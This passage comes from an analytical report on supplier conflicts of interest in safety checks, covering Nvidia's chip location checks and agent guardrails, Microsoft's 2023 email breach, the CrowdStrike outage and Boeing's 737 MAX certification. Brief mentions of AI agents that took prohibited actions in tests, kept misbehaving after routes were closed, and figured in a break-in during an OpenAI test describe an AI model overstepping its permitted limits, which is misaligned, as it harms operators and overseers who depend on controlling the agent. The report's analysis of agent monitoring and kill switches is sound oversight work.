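But the argument is weak against location checks, because the chip only signs a number, which doesn't let anyone shut it down. The checks do reveal where a customer's data centres are, which matters to armies and to companies with secret projects, and they require a network connection, which the most secure sites avoid. These are reasons to grant exemptions and handle the records carefully. Nvidia itself calls Fleet Intelligence secure and says that it can only read information from the machines on which customers install it.

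Nvidia's insistence on user control is a better principle for AI agents than for chip exports. A bank wants its agent contained, so it makes sense for the bank to control Sentry, the watchdog in Nvidia's agent platform. In a smuggling case the user is the suspect, and can decline an optional check.

### Commercial motive or security motive

The incentive model helps explain why Nvidia built agent guardrails quickly and location checks slowly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that either guardrail saves Nvidia 0.06 in harm. An agent guardrail costs 3 to develop and adds 5 to profits from chip sales. A location check costs only 0.5, because the keys are already in the chips, but Nvidia loses 5 in profits on chips that would have gone to smugglers. In the last row, the check also helps Nvidia's customers win export licences, which are worth 8 to Nvidia.

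| Guardrail | Harm saved for Nvidia | Profit from changed sales | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent guardrail | 0.06 | +5 | 3 | +2.06 |
| Location check, no effect on licences | 0.06 | −5 | 0.5 | −5.44 |
| Location check that helps win licences | 0.06 | +3 | 0.5 | +2.56 |

The last row resembles Nvidia's situation since 17 November, when exports to much of Southeast Asia began to require licences. Nvidia announced its tracking requirement 13 days later. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval. The licence requirement had made the check profitable, so the regulator did not have to build anything itself.

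The estimated loss of 5 may be too high. When Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip that a smuggler doesn't get will go to an honest buyer instead, so the check costs Nvidia only about 0.44. By that estimate, Nvidia would neglect location checks but do little to oppose them.

Nvidia's opposition to an off-switch reveals little about its motives, because an honest engineer and a sales manager would both oppose one. Location checks are a better test, since the security objection to them is weak and the commercial one may be strong. Nvidia had the software by December 2025 but left it optional for most of the following year. Its sudden change coincided with new licensing rules and anger in Congress, and there is no sign of a technical advance that would explain it. Huang told senators that he had only recently seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly, which could also explain the change,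 though as a political decision rather than a security one.

Outsiders could learn more about Nvidia's motives from what it does next. If security is its main concern, it should be glad to let BIS or accredited auditors run the landmark servers, so that the system doesn't depend on one company. No accreditation scheme for such auditors exists yet. Nvidia could also extend attestation in Fleet Intelligence to the Hopper chips and publish how many chips have stopped sending data and how many cases it has reported to the government. A company that mainly wants to protect sales would keep the results to itself and stop at the customers it has already named.

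Nvidia's files from 2025 are the most direct evidence of whether its security argument against location checks was sincere. The argument was sincere if its engineers warned that the checks would endanger customers, but not if they advised that the checks were safe and managers worried about losing buyers. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records. Employees could also come forward. In May the Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, as Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reported. The bill would also protect them from dismissal, but it needs the House's approval to become law.

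## Microsoft and other cloud companies that sell security for their own platforms

Nvidia's guardrails for agents are too new to have much of a track record, but cloud companies have sold protection for their own platforms for well over a decade, and some of their failures are well documented. Microsoft is the most useful example because it makes the operating system on most office computers, runs one of the largest clouds and sells security products for both.

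### Where the cloud company's duty stops

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under what they call the shared responsibility model. Amazon describes its own part as security "of" the cloud and the customer's part as security "in" the cloud. The division depends on what the customer rents.

| What the customer rents | What the cloud company secures | What the customer secures |
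|---|---|---|
| Virtual computers | Buildings, hardware and the software that shares machines among customers | Operating system, applications, accounts and data |
| Storage | All of the above, plus the operating system and the storage software | Access settings, accounts and data |
| A finished application, such as email | Everything up to and including the application | Accounts, devices and data |

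Customers of Amazon's storage service, S3, keep files in containers called buckets, which stay private unless the customer opens them. In June 2017 a researcher at the security company UpGuard found that Deep Root Analytics, a contractor for the Republican National Committee, had left a bucket open to anyone who knew its web address. It held personal details of about 198 million American voters. Under the shared responsibility model, Deep Root was to blame because Amazon's software had worked as Deep Root configured it.

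That is a fair verdict on one customer, but many others made similar mistakes with settings that Amazon had designed. One setting opened a storage bucket to "authenticated users", which sounds like a company's own staff but meant anyone with an Amazon cloud account.

Two months after the Deep Root discovery, Amazon launched Macie, a paid service that searches customers' buckets for sensitive data. Amazon must have started work on it earlier, so the timing proves nothing. Other companies built businesses on finding customers' cloud mistakes. In 2018 Amazon added a free setting that blocks public access across an account, and in April 2023, 17 years after S3 launched, it began turning the block on for every new bucket. Some customers run public websites from their buckets, so Amazon had a good reason not to impose the block on existing ones, but that reason hardly applies to new buckets. The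 free default also helps the most careless customers, who are the least likely to buy a scanner.

### The theft of officials' email

The 2023 theft of American officials' email involved a failure in security that Microsoft, rather than its customers, was responsible for. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a small piece of data that proves who they are, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can sign tokens for other people's accounts. Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government, obtained a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts.

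The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes two mistakes that made the key far more powerful than it should have been. First, Microsoft left the key active after March 2021, when it had meant to retire it. Microsoft replaced consumer keys by hand, but stopped that year after the manual process led to a major outage, and it had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active. Second, Microsoft had begun listing consumer and business keys in one place without properly updating the software that had to tell them apart, so a consumer key could open business mailboxes, which it should never do. The group could therefore get into almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

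From May 2023 the hacking group Storm-0558 read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the American ambassador to China. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department noticed the intrusion first. Its security staff saw something odd on 15 June, and the next day a rule they had written raised several alerts. The rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, looked for unusual patterns in MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. It had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been innocent, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft. Microsoft assumed at first that someone had stolen a password or compromised a device, and it took ten days to work out that the intruders were forging tokens.

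The department could write this rule only because it paid for a premium licence that included the log. Under the shared responsibility model, customers monitor their own accounts, but Microsoft charged extra for a log they needed to do so. The department used that log to discover Microsoft's own failure.

### What the Review Board found

The Board was a panel of American officials and private experts that the government set up to study major cyber incidents. It concluded that the theft was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked, and Microsoft had not detected the loss of its most sensitive secret. The Board suggested that Microsoft's leaders consider prioritizing security over new features until the company had made substantial improvements.

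The Board's findings on how Microsoft reported the theft are the most relevant to conflicts of interest. On 6 September 2023 Microsoft wrote in a blog post that the group had most probably taken the key from a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when it fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of such a dump, and told the Board so in November. It corrected the post only on 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked when it would. Microsoft said it had been debating when to publish an update as its investigation progressed. The investigation might justify delaying a new explanation, but Microsoft could have withdrawn the old one without investigating further. Until the correction, customers had a reassuring account of a theft that Microsoft could not explain, and still could not when the Board finished its work.

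The Board also had a possible conflict of interest, because its deputy chair, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, one of Microsoft's main rivals in security, though he left the company in 2020. The conflict doesn't seem to have distorted the findings, since Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised. Nadella had already told staff to choose security whenever it clashed with another priority, and Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security.

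The Board was independent of Microsoft but not of the government. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Board, which was examining Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies.

### Charging for the logs

Microsoft changed its logging fees much faster than it corrected its blog post. In July 2023, after critics complained of a "logging tax", it agreed to drop the fees, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Relents, Offers Free Critical Logging to All 365 Customers*. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities* noted that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, was already arguing that technology companies should supply good audit logs at no extra charge.

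Microsoft took longer to deliver the logs, opening 30 formerly premium ones to standard customers in stages, starting with 11 for its video and social tools. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Finally Delivers Promised Audit Events to Purview Audit Standard Tenants* gave June 2024, a year after the State Department's alert, as the expected arrival date for the mailbox log that had exposed the theft.

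Storing logs costs money, but Microsoft's quick agreement to give them away suggests that cost was not the main obstacle. The obstacle may have been that a supplier can gain more by selling a safeguard as an extra than by including it for everyone, as the earlier arithmetic shows. Suppose a guardrail costs 3 to develop and prevents 6 of harm at each of four customers, and the supplier bears 1.8 of each 6. If the supplier includes the guardrail for everyone, it gains 4.2 (4 × 1.8 − 3). Each customer bears the remaining 4.2 of its harm, so it might pay 4 for the guardrail as an extra. If two customers buy it, the supplier gains 8.6 (2 × 5.8 − 3), about twice as much, while the other two stay exposed.

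Microsoft has a lot of security revenue to protect. In January 2023 Nadella said its security business had brought in more than $20 billion over the previous year, about nine times CrowdStrike's revenue. That was still a small part of Microsoft's global revenue, which is now $331.8 billion, according to The Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026).

Microsoft can also profit from its own security failures. Engadget's *The FTC's Microsoft antitrust probe reportedly focuses on software bundling* summarises ProPublica's reports on the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft identity service. After the attack, Microsoft offered American agencies a free trial of its advanced security products. Many accepted, including all the military services, and began paying when the trial ended because switching to another product would have been inconvenient.

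ProPublica also reported that Microsoft had known about the flaw and kept quiet, because a fix would have made logging in more awkward while the company was competing for government contracts. If the report is right, this is a clear case of a supplier rejecting a guardrail that would reduce its sales. But the report relies heavily on a former employee's account.

### The CrowdStrike outage

An operator can avoid Microsoft's conflict of interest by buying security from another company. Many large companies were buying theirs from CrowdStrike by July 2024, when it caused one of the largest computer outages in history.

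Part of CrowdStrike's Falcon software ran in the Windows kernel, where it could monitor almost everything and was hard for intruders to switch off. CrowdStrike frequently sent it small files describing new kinds of attack. On 19 July one of these files made Falcon look for a 21st value in a list of 20, so it tried to read memory outside the list. An error like this in an ordinary program crashes only that program, but in the kernel it crashes the whole computer. Because Falcon loaded at startup, many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

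CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Microsoft estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos*. The economic damage was disproportionately large because so many airlines, banks and hospitals used Falcon.

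CrowdStrike did not own the platform it was protecting, so it had no reason to hide flaws in Windows. But it tested its own files, and a bug in its automatic checker let the faulty one through. CrowdStrike then released the file to everyone at once. Customers could delay new versions of Falcon, but not these files. Carelessness probably explains most of this, although CrowdStrike also sells a fast response to new attacks, which gave it a reason to skip a slow rollout.

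CrowdStrike's reporting was much better than Microsoft's had been. It published a preliminary explanation within a week and a detailed one in early August, and in both it blamed its own software. Admitting fault is easier when millions of computers have visibly crashed. CrowdStrike then began releasing files like the one that caused the crashes in stages and gave customers control over when to install them.

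### Who may work in the Windows kernel

After the outage, a Microsoft spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company could not close off Windows as Apple closes off its computers, because of a commitment it made to the European Commission in 2009. Microsoft had promised to let other companies' security products use the same Windows interfaces as its own.

The undertaking requires equal access, so Microsoft could have closed the kernel to other security companies if it had also closed it to Defender, its own security product. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to change its security design within competition law and had never raised a security concern about the undertaking. Apple began moving security companies out of its kernel in 2019, but its task was easier because it did not sell a competing security suite to businesses.

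Microsoft's answer is the Windows endpoint security platform, which became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* says the platform lets security companies protect computers while relying less on kernel components. Windows monitors the kernel, reports activity to the security product and blocks activity on the product's instruction. If the product crashes, Windows should keep running.

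Security vendors do not have to leave the Windows kernel yet. ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* explains that Microsoft has not banned kernel drivers, and that CrowdStrike will use the platform alongside its own. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to support the platform this quarter. Support from CrowdStrike and Defender is due in the first quarter of 2027, though Microsoft describes Defender's version as a preview.

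The engineering case for moving security software out of the Windows kernel is strong, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. The competitors' worry is also reasonable. A company that depends on Microsoft's platform sees only what Microsoft chooses to pass on, and the first version covers files, processes, the Windows registry and a component that manages system resources. If Defender kept a fuller view through the kernel, rivals that had left it would miss attacks that Defender caught, giving customers a reason to buy Defender instead. ilSoftware.it also warns that security companies may lose some independence as detection comes to depend on a central part of Windows.

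Microsoft could address the worry by moving Defender fully onto the platform, on the same terms as other vendors. An outside laboratory could then run the same attacks against Defender and a rival that uses only the platform, and publish what each missed. The results would be more informative than the 2009 promise, because Microsoft could document every interface accurately and still not provide one that a competitor needs.

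### The inquiries into bundled security

Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, proposed on 16 October to give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software. The status would let the CMA impose rules on the company, including on how it bundles security products. The proposal covers Microsoft's Agent 365 where it performs security functions. The CMA provisionally found that Microsoft has a strong position in security software and that customers face barriers to switching. The status does not imply wrongdoing. Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026) reports that the final decision is due by 13 February 2027.

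Microsoft disagrees with the CMA and says all its products are open and work with competitors' services (Dhar, 2026, *UK watchdog proposes tougher scrutiny of Microsoft software*). The US Federal Trade Commission is also investigating Microsoft. By February it had sent formal demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors and was asking about the bundling of AI, security and identity software, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Sophia (*FTC ramps up scrutiny of Microsoft over AI, cloud practices, questions rivals*).

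These inquiries concern competition, which overlaps only partly with safety. Bundling can give competent protection to small firms that would never have bought it, but it can also deprive the independent companies that find Microsoft's mistakes of revenue. A rule that made Microsoft unbundle its basic protections would probably do harm. Requiring equal access to Windows and separate prices for the advanced products would keep the benefits of bundling and give competitors a chance.

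### Independent companies that get bought

Even a successful independent security company may not stay independent. Wiz, founded in 2020, scans customers' accounts on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds for mistakes such as open storage buckets. Its researchers have also found serious flaws in the clouds themselves. During the 2023 email theft, they argued that the stolen key could have opened more services than Microsoft had said. Microsoft called many of their claims speculative.

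Google agreed in March 2025 to buy the security company Wiz for $32 billion in cash, after Wiz turned down a reported $23 billion the year before. The European Commission approved the deal without conditions in February 2026, reasoning that Google trails Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and that customers could switch to other security companies. Google completed the purchase in March 2026 and says that Wiz will keep serving customers of every cloud.

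Wiz's researchers still have good reason to look for flaws in Microsoft's cloud, perhaps more than before, since their discoveries now help the sales of their owner, Google. But the purchase weakens their scrutiny of Google. Comparing the number of flaws Wiz publishes in each cloud before and after the purchase would give some indication of this effect, though a fall in Google's number could also mean that Google was fixing problems privately and faster.

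A smaller purchase is more directly relevant to AI agents. Promptfoo made a widely used open-source tool that attacks AI applications to find weaknesses and compares models from different developers. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI said it would buy the company and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents. OpenAI did not disclose the price, but investors had valued Promptfoo at about $86 million the previous year, a small sum for a leading AI developer.

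OpenAI promised to keep the tool open source, so outsiders can still inspect or copy it. But the tool needs new attacks as models change, and the people who knew best how to write them now work for a company whose models they test. As with Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, the purchase brings a possible critic inside the company. Competition authorities ask whether customers will still have alternatives, which is a separate question from whether outsiders will still look for the buyer's mistakes.

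### What the platform's owner does better

The best evidence for having platform owners supply security comes from default settings. In October 2019 Microsoft began turning on a basic set of protections, including a second login step, for new business customers. It reported in 2022 that organisations using these settings had 80% fewer compromised accounts than its customers overall. The comparison is rough, because those organisations tend to be smaller and probably attract fewer determined attackers, but even half that reduction would be large.

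Defender has the same advantage on ordinary computers. It runs by default on Windows 11 and updates itself. *Microsoft quietly reveals whether you need a third-party antivirus software* (Windows Latest, 2026) reports that AV-Test, an independent laboratory, ranks it among the top products.

The platform's owner can also fix a problem for every customer at once. When Microsoft cancelled the stolen key in June 2023, it shut the intruders out of every affected organisation without any customer installing anything, and the group switched to phishing emails almost immediately. Patches for Windows are slower because they have to reach customers' own machines. Microsoft says that customers of its automatic patching service install updates over 40% faster than those who manage updates on their own servers. HotHardware's *Microsoft Overhauls Windows Security For Faster AI Threat Discovery* reports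 that Microsoft can also reverse a single faulty change without removing the rest of an update. A similar feature would have been useful to CrowdStrike's customers after its faulty update in July 2024.

A cloud company sees more of its platform than its customers do, but a customer is sometimes better at recognising unusual activity in its own accounts. Microsoft analyses more than 100 trillion security signals a day, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* (2026), and in 2023 only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. But the State Department found the theft, using one log and a rule it had written itself. The forged tokens looked valid to Microsoft's systems, while the department knew how its own mailboxes were normally used.

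### From computers to agents

For agents, the equivalent of the mailbox log is a record of every tool an agent has called and every request its guardrails have blocked. Microsoft sells much of its agent monitoring through Agent 365, which launched at $15 per user per month. At that price, a bank with 10,000 staff would pay $1.8 million a year. It is reasonable to charge for analysis and central management, but charging for the raw record would repeat the mistake of 2023, because the operator needs that record to find failures in the supplier's product as well as its own.

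Operators can also expect suppliers to cite shared responsibility when an agent misbehaves. If the invoice agent changes a vendor's bank details, its supplier may say that the bank using the agent gave it permission to write to the database. That answer is fair only if the supplier gave the agent narrow permissions by default and clearly explained what wider ones would allow. Amazon took 17 years to meet that standard with its storage buckets.

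The CrowdStrike outage is a warning for anyone who adds an outside guard to an agent. CrowdStrike (2026) is now connecting what it calls an AI Kill Switch to Nvidia's OpenShell runtime, so that a bank's security staff can stop an agent there. This gives the bank a guard from a company that did not build the runtime. But a faulty detection rule could wrongly flag thousands of agents at once, and Nvidia could one day limit what CrowdStrike sees. The bank should try new rules on a few agents first, and decide in advance what happens to unpaid invoices if the guard stops every agent.

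Patching carries over less well to AI agents. A programmer who fixes the faulty line in Falcon can be fairly sure that the same file won't crash it again. Closing off routes did not stop OpenAI's agents in July, because the models stayed the same. Retraining a model may reduce the behaviour, but it can also change how the agent handles ordinary invoices, and the supplier can't reverse one unwanted behaviour while keeping the rest.

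Guardrail failures are also harder to see. CrowdStrike's mistake was visible within minutes on millions of screens, whereas a bad payment that slips past a guardrail looks like any other payment. Independent testing partly solves this problem for antivirus customers, because laboratories such as AV-Test have spent two decades running the same malicious files against competing products. Operators of AI agents don't have tests as well established as these.

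## Boeing and the delegation of aircraft certification

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new aircraft design before it can carry passengers. But the FAA leaves most of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees, a practice known as delegated certification. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

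The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX under this system in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The most detailed account of what went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

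### How a manufacturer approves its own aircraft

Since 2005 the FAA has delegated certification work to companies through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). An authorised company sets up a unit of its own employees, who examine designs and test results on the FAA's behalf and decide whether they meet the agency's rules. The older system relied more on people the FAA appointed individually.

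| | Individual appointment | Boeing under ODA |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the representatives | The FAA | Boeing |
| Who pays them | Their employer, or their clients if they are consultants | Boeing |
| Whom they deal with | An FAA contact who oversees their work | Boeing managers, who pass issues on to the FAA |

The FAA changed the lines of contact partly to keep its specialists from getting too many questions. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't make the decisions the FAA would make, and that this check no longer existed.

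The FAA remains legally responsible for the result. It is supposed to handle the new and risky parts of a design itself, and it can remove a representative, though one removal took more than three years. Its office for Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to oversee about 1,500 representatives, or more than 60 for each engineer. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General (2020), the Transportation Department's watchdog, the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks at first and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

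### How Boeing classed the risk of MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some unusual manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down without any command from the pilots when a sensor shows that the wing is meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS was in effect a guardrail, and someone had to judge what would happen if it acted at the wrong moment.

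Aviation rules sort failures by their consequences. A "major" failure may occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one no more than about once in a billion. No single faulty part may cause a catastrophe. Boeing classed a mistaken MCAS activation in normal flight as major, so the rules did not require a second sensor to confirm the first.

If a sensor gave a false reading once in 100,000 hours (an invented number), one sensor would be just reliable enough where a failure is classified as major, but 10,000 times too unreliable where it is classified as catastrophic. If MCAS acted only when two independent sensors agreed, both would have to fail in the same hour to trigger it wrongly, which would happen about once in 10 billion hours. Every MAX already carried two sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

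The classification was based on the assumption that pilots would correct a mistaken activation within about four seconds. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents until 2018 but never gave it to the FAA, because no rule required it to. One slow reaction doesn't prove the classification was wrong, but it was a good reason to ask for a second opinion. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, which made a quick response less likely.

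Boeing already knew how to build the safeguards that the MAX lacked. Its earlier version of the system, for the Air Force's KC-46 tanker, used two sensors, moved the tail only once per activation and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the controls.

### What the FAA learned as the design changed

| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, Speed Trim, and a representative agrees | Early briefings present MCAS as a change to Speed Trim |
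| December 2015 | A representative asks whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS | The FAA does not hear of the question |
| 30 March 2016 | Managers approve a redesign that lets MCAS act at lower speeds and move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6 | Hours later, an official who doesn't know of the redesign agrees to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| June 2016 | A representative questions repeated activations, and colleagues find no real breach of the requirements | The FAA does not hear of the concern |
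| November 2016 to January 2017 | Boeing submits two safety assessments that cover MCAS, one in November and a revised version of the other in January | The FAA, which had kept their approval for itself, delegates the first to Boeing in December and the second in January |
| March 2017 | | The FAA certifies the aircraft |

Boeing's representatives raised the right concerns years before the crashes. They had the expertise that delegation is meant to use, but their colleagues explained the concerns away, and nobody was required to report them to the regulator.

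Boeing says it often told the FAA about MCAS, by name, and about its wider range, which is partly true. Courthouse News reported that government staff involved in flight testing knew about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. Boeing had failed to submit certification documents describing the changes, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). According to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*, the FAA's flight-test staff didn't pass on what they knew, and its certification officials concentrated on the larger engines and the landing gear.

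An international panel of aviation authorities believed that the FAA's engineers would probably have found the danger if they had fully understood MCAS. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the FAA had also missed a serious battery flaw that led it to ground Boeing's 787 in 2013.

Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. Its staff wrote in 2013 that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because a new system could mean more training and longer manuals. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training.

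The committee could not tell whether Boeing's staff had deceived the FAA or judged badly. In a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one person, one of those two pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Even without proof of lying, the errors don't look like ordinary carelessness, because leaving out the second sensor, the mention of MCAS in the manual and the test pilot's result all made the aircraft cheaper to sell or easier to certify.

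### Pressure on the people doing the checking

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its own representatives. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing deserves some credit for asking, but the committee got the results from a whistleblower, and two senior managers of the MAX programme told committee staff that they had known of the survey and did not think the pressure was significant. The figures leave out everyone who didn't reply, and they don't show how many decisions the pressure changed. Still, with nearly a third of those who answered afraid to complain, a lack of complaints would have been weak evidence that there was no pressure.

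The FAA's employees felt pressure too. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents from its certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff surveyed answered, so the true share could be quite different. But the committee documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including one about the 787's lightning protection. Moving Boeing's representatives onto the government's payroll would not have removed this kind of pressure.

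The FAA was also slow to ground the aircraft. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

### The case for delegation

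The FAA has relied on delegation for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026) puts the number of certification engineers at the FAA at roughly 400 and the number of engineers at Boeing at 40,000 or more. Even if Congress paid for another thousand FAA engineers, the agency would have to recruit many of them from the manufacturers, and their knowledge of a particular aircraft would soon go out of date.

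Flying also became much safer while the FAA relied on delegation. In August 2018 the agency reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% over 20 years. One passenger died on an American airline between 2010 and 2018. A system that routinely approved dangerous aircraft could hardly have produced that record, though better pilot training, collision warnings and weather forecasts also contributed. The record is weak evidence about the MAX, however, because the American figures exclude both crashes, which happened to foreign airlines.

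Defenders also say that Boeing and the FAA followed the rules. Two senior Republicans on the House committee said so in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, adding that some of the underlying assumptions needed another look. Committee Republicans called the majority's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. In 2021, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that it had still left the FAA with a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. This finding is a better defense of the people involved than of the process, which needs changing if people can follow it correctly while the regulator misunderstands a critical system.

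The evidence supports keeping delegation but changing its terms. Boeing's engineers could have kept doing the technical work and still been allowed to call the FAA.

### What Congress and the FAA changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA critical safety information, including details of systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve new representatives, who may contact the agency directly, and can fine managers who interfere with their work. The law also protects whistleblowers at manufacturers.

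These changes address most of the failures in the MCAS case, but they depend on enforcement. Peter DeFazio, the House committee's chairman, promised to press the FAA to carry out the law "without delay" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2021). The DOT Office of Inspector General doubted that the FAA's oversight could spot the next serious risk at Boeing and made 14 recommendations, all of which the agency accepted. In 2024 an expert panel required by the law found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had made interference harder, but that managers could still punish representatives through their pay and furlough ranking.

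The FAA also stopped letting Boeing's representatives issue airworthiness certificates for some aircraft. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA began issuing them itself for the MAX in November 2019 and for the 787, after production defects, in February 2022.

The FAA took two attempts to return to Boeing the power to issue certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft. According to View from the Wing, FAA officials first tried in August 2023, and the inspector general later found that they had no objective criteria for the decision and had based the 787 part of it on three inspections. That attempt ended when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported that its findings on production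 quality were comparable whichever of them had issued the certificates. Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has issued the certificates for every new MAX and 787, while the FAA continues its inspections and audits.

Alternating weeks was a sensible test, since the factories and the period were the same and only the signatory differed. But the FAA's announcement gave no figures, and Boeing's inspectors knew they were being compared. A difference in how well each side caught rare defects would also be hard to detect this way. Suppose each side certified 200 aircraft, two of which had a serious defect. If the FAA caught both of its two and Boeing caught one, nobody could tell whether the difference was luck.

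The test also couldn't show whether Boeing would approve another flawed design. MCAS was part of the MAX's approved design, so an inspector who compared a finished aircraft with that design would have passed the aircraft. The returned power does not let Boeing approve new designs such as the MAX 7 and MAX 10 on its own. The test's results are more relevant to another failure from the same period. In 2017 a Boeing representative knew that a required warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft but did not tell the FAA, and Boeing kept delivering the planes.

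### What carries over to AI agents

Expertise is as scarce in AI as in aviation. Few people outside a developer understand its newest model, so its own staff will have to do much of the testing. The MAX shows that a company's own staff can find a fault and still fail to prevent an accident. Similarly, before the Hugging Face break-in, one team at OpenAI saw warning signs and another let the test continue. Developers could protect testers' pay and let them report directly to someone outside the company, as the 2020 law tries to do for Boeing's representatives.

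AI developers work under time pressure, as Boeing did. Boeing was racing to match a more efficient Airbus, and the MAX's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because its competitors were moving quickly.

Changes after approval may be an even bigger problem for AI than for aircraft. Boeing made MCAS about four times as strong without updating the certification plans, and the people who had agreed to the old version kept relying on that version. A supplier can replace the model behind a bank's invoice agent overnight and describe it as a minor update. The bank should insist that an approval covers one version of the model, its tools and its permissions, and that significant changes to any of these require new tests. Retesting after every change would be slow, so the bank and the supplier need to agree in advance which changes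 are significant. The supplier should not decide alone because, like Boeing, it has a reason to describe a new system as an addition to an old one.

AI has no equivalent of the airworthiness standard. Aviation engineers can specify how often a part may fail because they have decades of records and parts that fail fairly predictably. An AI agent may fail because an attacker has found a new way to trick it, so past failure rates are a poor guide. Even the best models in Zhao and Lin's tests sometimes took prohibited actions, and no authority has set an acceptable rate of such failures for a payments desk.

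The United States also has no AI regulator with the FAA's powers. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, take over inspections and ground a whole fleet, and Boeing's representatives act on its behalf. No American agency approves AI models before release, so a developer's employees represent only the developer. Some lawmakers propose licensing private verifiers instead. Congress could fix Boeing's arrangement by giving the FAA more information and control, but it would have to create an AI regulator before a developer's staff could certify anything on that regulator's behalf.

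## Auditors paid by the company they audit: SOC 2, credit ratings and the Gujarat experiment

Boeing's representatives worked for Boeing, which chose and paid them. Many industries use a halfway arrangement, in which an outside firm does the checking but the company being checked still chooses and pays it. Listed companies buy audits of their accounts this way, borrowers buy credit ratings, and software companies buy reports on their security. An outside auditor has its own licence and reputation to protect, but if it finds too many problems, it may lose the client to an auditor that finds fewer.

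AI suppliers already pay the auditors who assess them. If a bank asks the company that sells its invoice agent for proof of good security, the bank will probably receive a SOC 2 report.
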